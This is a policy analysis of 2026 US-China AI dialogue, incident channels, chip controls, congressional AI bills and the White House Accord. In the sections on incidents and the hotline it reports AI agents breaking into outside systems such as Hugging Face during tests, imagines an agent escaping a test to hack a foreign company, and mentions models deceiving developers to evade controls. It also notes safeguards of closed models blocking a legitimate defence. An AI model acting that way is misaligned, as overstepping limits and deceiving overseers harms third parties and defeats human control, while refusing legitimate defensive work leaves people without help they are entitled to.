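Trump visited Xi in Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to open a direct dialogue on AI safety, but gave no details, according to *For Trump in China, a tonal shift yields few results* (2026). Michael Kratsios had earlier accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

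China had reasons to talk that had little to do with safety. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Beijing wanted to prevent new American tariffs and export controls, and that a dialogue on AI was an easy way to help keep relations calm. Fudan University in Shanghai gave a more hopeful assessment, crediting the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework. The first session took place four months later.

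### Washington, September 2026

That session took place in New York on September 20, during trade talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Bessent proposed that the governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

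Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council for something similar on September 23. He wanted governments to begin with simple agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify them, and then build a global alert system. The United States and China started with the alert system instead, probably because it doesn't restrict anyone's models.

On the morning of September 24, Trump gave little sign that he was about to make an agreement on AI. He wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China's position was the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

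Both governments then published lists of what the leaders had agreed: the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list's passage on AI.

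| | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both countries will call AI "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

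The two versions agree on the substance, but there is not much of it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. The governments also left open:

- whether a government has to send a warning or may keep quiet
- how soon after an incident it should do so
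- which agency sends the message, and which one receives it
- whether the channel covers criminals who misuse a model, or only models that act against their developers' wishes

The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. An accident with an AI-controlled weapon could fall under either arrangement or neither.

Kratsios then wrote that dialogue, which he supported, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That position does not rule out a narrow agreement between the two countries, but it would make such an agreement harder to extend to others.

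### Shenzhen, November 2026

The channel was apparently not ready by the next summit. According to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, Bessent told an American audience about a week beforehand that the two countries were still setting up a direct line for prompt warnings of serious incidents (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump then told NBC that they both thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. His openness to minimum guardrails was still a change from September, when he saw no need for any guardrail beyond the Justice Department.

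Bessent was more specific the next day. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he first spoke of "any military decisions" and later said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. An agreement that covers every decision would rule out a drone that chooses its own targets, but under one that covers only the start of a major operation, a commander could order an attack and leave the rest to machines. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

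The official Chinese account does not confirm Bessent's version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or military decisions. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it is close to China's public position. But China has not formally endorsed Bessent's version, as it did the Lima statement, so it could easily deny having agreed.

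Neither government appears to have announced a session of the AI dialogue in November. Yonhap had thought the leaders' meeting might be the promised exchange. If so, AI took up only part of an hour in which they also discussed trade, Iran and Taiwan. By contrast, the two countries' new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13, and China's commerce ministry announced it, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials may have discussed AI privately, but they had no obvious reason to hide a meeting that both governments had publicly promised.

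### How an incident channel would work

Berkowitz reported that some people have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The actual hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, carried written messages. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, some messages had taken hours to arrive. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship and were not joining the war. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have misread the flights.

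An AI channel could prevent the same kind of mistake. Suppose an American company discovers that one of its agents has got out of a test and broken into a Chinese company's computers:

1. The American company tells the US government, although no federal AI law requires it to.
2. Officials decide that the incident is serious enough and warn Beijing. They describe what the agent did, how to recognise it, and whether the company has stopped it.
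3. Chinese officials find and isolate the affected machines. They also have some reason to believe that the break-in was not an American attack.
4. The governments stay in touch until they are confident that the agent is no longer running anywhere.

Two later Cold War agreements are closer to what the channel would need. In 1971 the superpowers defined which incidents they had to report to each other immediately, namely any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, American and Soviet captains had to keep their distance, signal their intentions and avoid simulated attacks on each other's ships. Naval officers met every year to review what had gone wrong. These rules made collisions less likely, whereas a channel alone helps only after an incident.

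The comparison is imperfect in several ways. Navies know where their ships are, but AI incidents usually begin inside private companies, so a government may not know about an incident in time to warn of it.

It is also hard to tell an accident from an attack. When two warships collide, both crews see it, but a government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to blame a runaway model, and the other side might be unable to disprove it. An honest warning could also hurt the government that sends it, because it might reveal what a secret model can do or which weaknesses it exploited. Governments will be tempted to wait until they know more, and by then an agent may have copied itself or broken into other systems.

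Nuclear accidents are rare, but companies and governments deal with cyberattacks every day. Officials will ignore the warnings if the threshold for sending them is too low, and will miss the early signs of a serious problem if it is too high. The governments could begin with a short list of incidents that call for a warning, such as an AI agent that is out of its developer's control and active in the other country, and add to it as they gain experience.

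A channel for emergencies is useful only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has often withheld communication when it is angry, whereas the United States tends to think communication matters most in a crisis. Technical staff who speak regularly might be more reliable than ministers, especially if both governments agree to keep the channel open during other disputes.

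### Chip export controls

The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new measures also apply to data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 is still the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own.

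Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington. China sees little sense in discussing shared safety while the United States tries to keep it from building better models. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, made the point more generally at the Security Council in September, warning that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

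The Trump administration considers America's lead in AI a safety measure. Bessent told CNBC that the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. The argument has some merit, since American testers have found that some Chinese models are far more likely to carry out malicious requests. But it does not account for accidents with American models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked it. Its chief executive told the Security Council that it used an open Chinese model instead.

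The chip export controls did not stop the two governments from agreeing on a dialogue, but they are a much bigger obstacle to an agreement limiting what models can do. China would suspect that such a limit was meant to lock in the American lead. The United States would worry that China was using the talks to get better chips and would then ignore the limit, so verification would be important.

Washington could offer China chips in return for safety commitments, but any chips good enough to interest China would also help it build more powerful models. If China later broke its commitments, the chips would be hard to take back. Such a deal would also be politically difficult because some members of Congress want to tighten chip controls further through the defense bill. It seems more realistic to keep incident warnings separate from chip policy, as the two governments have more or less done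 so far.

### A first step or a gesture?

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make the relationship more durable and less dependent on the two leaders (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Ng reported that George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks the governments may want to build trust on easier subjects, such as farm trade, before they turn to AI and chips.

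Sarah Kreps of Cornell University doubts that the United States and China will do much together. She told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both see AI as a means of global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Other analysts in the article expected modest steps at most.

The Cold War hotline offers only limited grounds for optimism. It was also a modest step, and the superpowers signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after agreeing to it. However, they had been negotiating about tests for years, so the hotline hardly explains the treaty. The Geneva talks of 2024 are a more recent reason for scepticism, because they also looked like a first step and led to no further meetings. The 2026 talks have more support from the leaders and a more practical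 aim. Even without any limits on models, a working channel would justify the effort, because it could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation. But whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had their hotline running within about ten weeks of signing a detailed agreement on how it would work, China and the United States had not announced that their channel was open ten weeks after the Washington summit.

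Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and because the AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks, a new trade war could easily end it. Disputes over other issues have stopped talks before, as in July 2024, when China suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

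## June to September 2026: federal bills stall and companies sign a voluntary accord

The warning channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 depends on American companies first telling their government about incidents, but no federal law requires them to. That summer, members of Congress proposed mandatory incident reports, outside audits and a power to stop a model's release, but Congress had passed none of these proposals by December. The Trump administration relied instead on voluntary arrangements, above all an accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29.

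### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. Two more representatives from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A discussion draft has no formal status in Congress. The sponsors wanted comments from experts and the public before introducing a bill, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

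The draft is 269 pages long, but its main requirements would not affect most companies that only use AI, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). They would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California and New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft exempts developers with revenue of $50 million or less. The state laws have no such exemption from their basic duties. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before selling anything, so the exemption could apply to some serious developers.

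The heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, these large developers would have to:

- publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally
- set thresholds for catastrophic risk and explain how they assess it
- protect their model weights against theft
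- hire a licensed auditor to check all this

Smaller frontier developers would still have to publish a report with each new model and tell CAISI about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law would be entitled to reinstatement and double back pay if the company retaliated.

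Most of this comes from California's SB 53, with a few changes to the definitions. The thresholds for a catastrophic risk stay the same, but the harm no longer has to come from a single incident. A model that could do $1 million of damage at each of 1,500 factories, in separate attacks, might exceed the $1 billion threshold.

The draft also counts events as critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt, so companies would have to report some near misses that California's law does not cover. However, the Future of Privacy Forum points out that its definition leaves out models that deceive their developers to get around controls, which the state laws include. That looks like a mistake, because such deception may be one of the earliest warnings a developer gets.

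#### Licensed auditors

The audit requirement is the most original part of the draft. Large developers would have to hire an auditor within a year of the law's passage and repeat the audit every six months. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough to deal with catastrophic risks. The second check matters because a company can fully comply with a weak framework, and California's law deals mostly with the first.

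Developers would choose their own auditors, which is an obvious problem. Credit-rating agencies had a similar relationship with banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and they gave top grades to mortgage securities that soon collapsed. The draft offers some protection, because CAISI would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that was not independent or used obsolete methods. CAISI could also order an extra audit after an incident. But the draft would make auditors immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, which would remove one reason for them to be strict.

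CAISI would need much more expertise to supervise this system. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, allow it to charge fees, and let it pay technical experts more than the usual civil-service rates. The draft would also establish CAISI in law, so that a new president or commerce secretary could not abolish it by executive action. Congress failed to pass such a law for CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

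Under the draft, violations could cost a company up to $1 million each, and every day would count as a separate violation. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this may be less strict than state law, because New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $3 million for repeat violations and none of the states clearly limits the total to $1 million a day. That seems right for a company that breaks several rules at once. But a single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million under the draft, and it is not clear that a state could collect nearly as much.

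#### The three-year ban on state laws

In return, for three years states could not make or enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI, and the draft would not affect general laws or ordinary lawsuits for damages. Roll Call quotes a document from Trahan's office that lists some of the state laws at stake: the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois, California's law on disclosing training data, and part of its law on watermarks. The document describes the frontier-model laws as "federalized", but the draft does not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

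This is far narrower than the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, and it comes with a federal standard. But development and use are hard to separate. A state could probably still require a chatbot to remind children that it is not a person. If the state required companies to train their chatbots not to discuss methods of suicide, a court might treat that as a rule about development, although both rules have the same purpose.

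Trahan's summary gives an end date for the ban on state laws but not for the federal duties. The draft would therefore stop states from going beyond the federal duties for three years and then allow them to add stricter rules, unless Congress extended the ban. Congress has extended a temporary ban of this kind before. In 1998 it barred states from taxing internet access for three years, and after several extensions it made the ban permanent in 2016.

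The draft would do little for global governance. Its chapter on international cooperation covers coalitions of like-minded governments that would promote American technical standards. China could not join unless the US Trade Representative certified that it complied with World Trade Organization rules.

### Objections to the draft

Safety groups objected mainly to preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would make the federal standard a ceiling rather than a floor. His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

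That is a good test, and the draft comes closer to passing it than Steinhauser suggests. He complained that states had done more for child safety and consumers, but states could keep most of those laws because the laws concern the use of AI. For frontier models, the draft has a stronger audit system than any state's, but a longer reporting deadline than New York or Illinois, which allow 72 hours. Carson's objection is harder to answer. AI changes so fast that nobody can say which rules states will want in two years, and if Congress missed something, states would have to wait for it to act.

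The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy also found the draft inadequate. This was a serious setback because the bill's main selling point was bipartisan support. Trahan needed other Democrats to accept preemption, which the party had been united against in 2025.

The draft also offered fairly little to unions, which had opposed the 2025 moratorium. Employers already have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Under the draft, the notice would also have to state whether AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate its share of the job losses. The Labor Department would publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations and study a programme to help workers who lose their jobs to AI. These measures would give workers more information, but no right to bargain over how an employer uses AI.

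Some companies also opposed the draft. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, many observers thought it was unlikely to get through committee or pass the House. Industry had some reason to be disappointed, because the compliance costs that worry businesses most come from laws on hiring, lending and similar uses of AI, which the draft would leave in force. Frontier developers would get one national rule for three years, but would have to show auditors their unredacted safety documents twice a year.

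### Access to models before release

The draft did not require the government to test models before release. Trump had addressed pre-release testing a few days earlier in an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, mostly for cybersecurity and other national-security risks. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider leaving up to 30 days for government access when planning a release. The law firm also notes that, although Trump contrasted his approach with Biden's, the order continues part of Biden's approach, because the 2023 White House commitments also included safety and security testing.

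A bill to create an AI Safety Board would have given testers 45 days of access to models before release, but Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it. The bill would have given testers 15 more days than the voluntary review does, but the larger difference is that it would have made review mandatory. A company in a hurry can decline a voluntary review, and the company in the greatest hurry may be the one whose model most needs testing. However, 45 days is a long delay in an industry that releases new models every few months, so Congress would have to be confident that the board could find something useful in that time.

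Members of Congress introduced another bill on the most capable models, the FRONTIER Act, in July and revised it in November.

### The summer's incidents

Over the summer, several leading companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Meta also disclosed an incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Google confirmed similar cases in September. Until then, concerns about loss of control had rested mostly on laboratory experiments and theory, and opponents could call the danger speculative. These incidents happened at several companies within months, and before the models were on sale, when many existing rules do not yet apply.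 The debate moved from whether anyone should check frontier models to who should do it, and it also focused more on blame. A class-action lawsuit accused OpenAI of violating California's computer-crime law, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had disregarded staff warnings months before the Hugging Face breach, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

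### The Senate draft

By September, senators were discussing a stronger bill than the House draft. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text, so what is known comes mainly from a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises its main points:

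- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- Federal law would override state AI laws.

A duty of care is stricter than a duty to publish a framework and follow it, because a court would ask whether the developer's precautions were adequate. But nobody would know exactly what a duty of care required until regulators or courts had decided some cases. Governor Hochul had objected to similar vagueness in New York's original bill.

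The power to block a release resembles the licensing system that Sam Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023, except that companies apparently would not need approval under the reported Senate plan and could release a model unless the government blocked it. This is easier on companies, but it works only if officials learn enough about a model before its release. The senators disagreed mainly about who should run the safety tests that would provide that information.

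Klobuchar said that any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The case for her position is strong, because federal experts have access to classified information about biological and nuclear weapons, and a company's own tests are a poor basis for deciding whether to block its product. However, the government has far fewer AI specialists than the companies, and a slow or badly staffed office could delay harmless models. Licensed auditors, as in the House draft, could be a compromise, although they might lack the necessary security clearances.

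### Why the talks stalled

On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any markup would have to be in the lame duck session and added, "I'm frustrated by that." He had already cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

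The immediate reason was that the two parties had not agreed on a text. Republicans needed at least seven Democrats to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats could demand real government testing in exchange for preemption. But stronger testing was harder for Republicans to accept, because the White House had called in March for broad preemption without a new federal AI regulator. Thune's involvement was a good sign, since he controlled the Senate's schedule, but he could not supply the Democratic votes and had little reason to spend floor time on a bill the president might veto.

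Trump was another obstacle because, Duball reports, he continued to oppose federal legislation. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of a bipartisan task force on AI from 2024, and that consensus was hard to reach. Obernolte had co-chaired that task force, and his draft with Trahan built on its work, so Johnson's remarks suggested little support for the draft. Johnson was right that Congress was working more slowly than the companies. But if Congress discards proposals whenever the technology changes, it will never be ready to pass any, which is an argument for giving an agency the power to update the rules.

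The election probably made both parties less willing to compromise. Democrats could hope to win a majority and write the bill themselves, and a vote on preemption shortly before the election would have annoyed many state officials in both parties. This is partly guesswork, since neither Cruz nor Klobuchar gave the election as the reason. The White House Accord did not cause the deadlock, which Everett and Gold reported early on the morning of September 29, before the companies signed the accord later that day.

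### The White House Accord

Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House after months of incidents and after some of these executives, most prominently Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had called for slowing frontier model development. The document they signed is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from the same day announced an executive order that makes "super intelligence" the government's official term for AI.

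Elon Musk signed for xAI (now part of SpaceX), Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Amodei for Anthropic and Sundar Pichai for Google. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the White House commitments in July 2023.

The text takes up about a page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company is supposed to have four layers of control:

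1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training as well as after release. This includes risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and the company has to ensure that its models do not hack other systems.
2. **An internal team.** A separate group checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
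3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

Banks and other large companies have long used much the same structure to control financial risks. It can work well because each layer may catch what the previous one missed. But American law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, and their auditors apply accounting standards that the companies did not write. The accord has no equivalent of either. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but for now each decides what its controls should achieve.

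The third layer is therefore weaker than the audits in the House draft. An auditor can find that a company's controls work "as intended" without showing that they are adequate. For example, if a company set an alarm to go off only after a model had been inside a stranger's computer for an hour, an auditor could confirm that the alarm worked as intended, even though a competent critic would say it was far too slow.

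The fourth layer depends on how independent the directors are. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. The four layers also include no rule for when a committee should stop a training run or a release, so even a determined committee would have none to apply. The accord is weaker on this point than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which included a promise to halt in the extreme case.

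#### Legal status

The accord created no regulatory requirements, and the government announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but promised to carry them out regardless. Here is how it compares with the two proposals in Congress whose terms are best known:

| | House draft: Great American AI Act | Senate draft: Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | White House Accord |
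|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $50 million in revenue; heaviest duties above $500 million | Developers of the most advanced models; no published threshold | The six signatories |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents, undergo audits | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
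| Who enforces it | CAISI, and federal and state attorneys general | The federal government, which could block a release | Nobody |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | No published figure | None |
| Effect on state law | Suspends laws on model development for three years | Overrides state AI laws; exact scope unpublished | None |

Asked about outside inspection, Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for somebody to get into such complex models, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused them. The first remark is in tension with the accord, whose third layer assumes that outsiders can at least assess a company's controls. The second concerns people who misuse models, but in the summer's incidents the models themselves had misbehaved. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act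 if a company falsely claimed in public to be following the accord.

Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Pascal is right that the accord does nothing about the race. A company that spends more on safety than its rivals still pays the whole cost, and the accord gives it no assurance that they will match its spending. But an internal team and an auditor can be useful even without a law, and companies that already have them may object less to a law requiring them.

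#### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates. A government task force known as the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs, began work in October and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3 the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

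| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

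The deadlines are voluntary too, and the last is only a goal. Four weeks is enough time to hire an auditor but not to audit a frontier developer, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The order is also a little odd, because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have the minimum standards that the auditors are supposed to check. Still, the deadlines improve on the accord itself, because the public will be able to see in January whether all six companies have announced a plan, and the government can ask them about the rest.

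### Did companies keep the promises of 2023?

The best evidence on whether companies will keep such promises comes from the White House commitments of July 2023, which were also voluntary. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed by then. They broke the eight commitments into detailed criteria and looked for public evidence that each company met them. The average score was slightly above half of the possible points, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%.

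The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, scoring 17% on average, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues could count only what was public, so a company with a low score may still have good security that it prefers not to describe. The problem with such a promise is that outsiders cannot tell a careful company that keeps quiet from a careless one. A year after the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä reached a compatible conclusion in MIT Technology Review, finding progress on red-teaming and watermarks but little on transparency or accountability.

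The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by requiring people outside the development team to check the controls, whereas the earlier text left most of the checking to the companies. It is also more specific about models that break into other systems. But it covers fewer subjects. Unlike the 2023 commitments, it does not ask for watermarks, research on risks to society such as bias, or public reports on each model's abilities.

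The lack of published reports may be the more serious weakness. The accord's four layers all operate inside a company or under contract to it, and none requires the company to publish an auditor's findings. If Wang and colleagues repeated their study for the accord, they might have to give many companies a zero without knowing whether they deserved it. The companies could avoid this by naming their auditors and publishing summaries of the results, as some already do with tests by outside evaluators.

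Biden presented the 2023 commitments as a first step towards regulation, so the companies had reason to think that the government would soon impose rules on those that did badly. Trump signed the accord while opposing legislation, so companies that ignore it have less to fear from the federal government. They may have more to fear from courts and from states such as California, whose requirements already apply to any of the six that train models above the threshold.

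## After the November 2026 elections: what Congress could pass

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and from January they will decide which AI bills come to a vote. They will still need some Republican senators to pass a bill. For it to become law, they will then need either President Trump's signature or many more Republican votes to override his veto.

### The votes

By the next morning Democrats had taken seven Senate seats from Republicans, for a total of at least 54, and the Associated Press estimated that they would hold about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*. Greene has since put the Senate figure at 56, which includes independents who sit with the party. If every member votes and every Democrat votes yes, the arithmetic for an AI bill is:

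| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None (Democrats can lose 37 of their own) |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 35 of about 180 |

Some Republican senators look open to supporting a federal AI law. Josh Hawley has proposed licensing frontier developers, and Todd Young helped organise Schumer's 2023 AI forums. Neither was up for election in 2026. Mike Rounds, who also helped organise the forums, joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in urging the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and AI-driven cyberattacks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. That is a start, though signing a letter to officials is much easier than supporting a bill that binds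 companies.

To override a veto, eleven Republican senators, a quarter of the party's members in the Senate, would have to vote against their own president. That is unlikely unless Trump vetoes something his party badly wants, such as the defense bill.

Democrats are also less united than assumed in the table. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Some of the new senators won in states that Trump carried and may be more cautious. If five Democrats opposed a bill, its supporters would need nine Republicans to end debate and 16 to override a veto.

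### Money and public opinion

Companies and investors spent heavily on the election. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one national standard in place of state AI laws. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into committees for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

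Leading the Future did not get its national standard, and the party that united against preemption in 2025 will control Congress from January. That does not show that voters rejected the industry's candidates, because the committee backed members of both parties. Many of its advertisements were about other subjects, so the result of any one race is weak evidence of voters' views on AI. The money may have more effect on legislators who want to avoid becoming targets in 2028, but that effect is difficult to measure.

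Polls show strong support for regulation in general. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of the voters in an exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

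Both results are easy to overinterpret. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety framework to a ban. The exit poll combined AI with data centers, so it also counted people who were mainly angry about their electricity bills. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) observes that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign. Members of Congress can safely conclude that voters want them to act on AI, but not that voters have a view on preemption.

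### The proposals of November 19

Two groups in the House published plans on November 19 that would let states keep stricter laws. One was Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte had introduced in July with Trahan, the Republican Scott Franklin and three other members. The July version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That made it a federal ceiling, and Trahan turned it into a floor. Her revision would also:

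- create an Office of AI Security
- allow the government to order a developer to correct problems
- require reports on a wider range of incidents

Corrective orders would fill a large gap in the earlier proposals, which relied mostly on disclosure, audits and fines. An auditor can find poor safeguards, and a fine can punish the company later, but an order can make the company improve them before anyone is hurt. Wider reporting matters because most of the summer's break-ins injured nobody, and many existing definitions of an incident require an injury. Congress would still have to decide how the new office relates to CAISI, which already tests models and has most of the government's contacts with developers.

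The other plan is the SAFE AI Act, for which Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline. They had not finished the text and were still asking experts for suggestions. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger".

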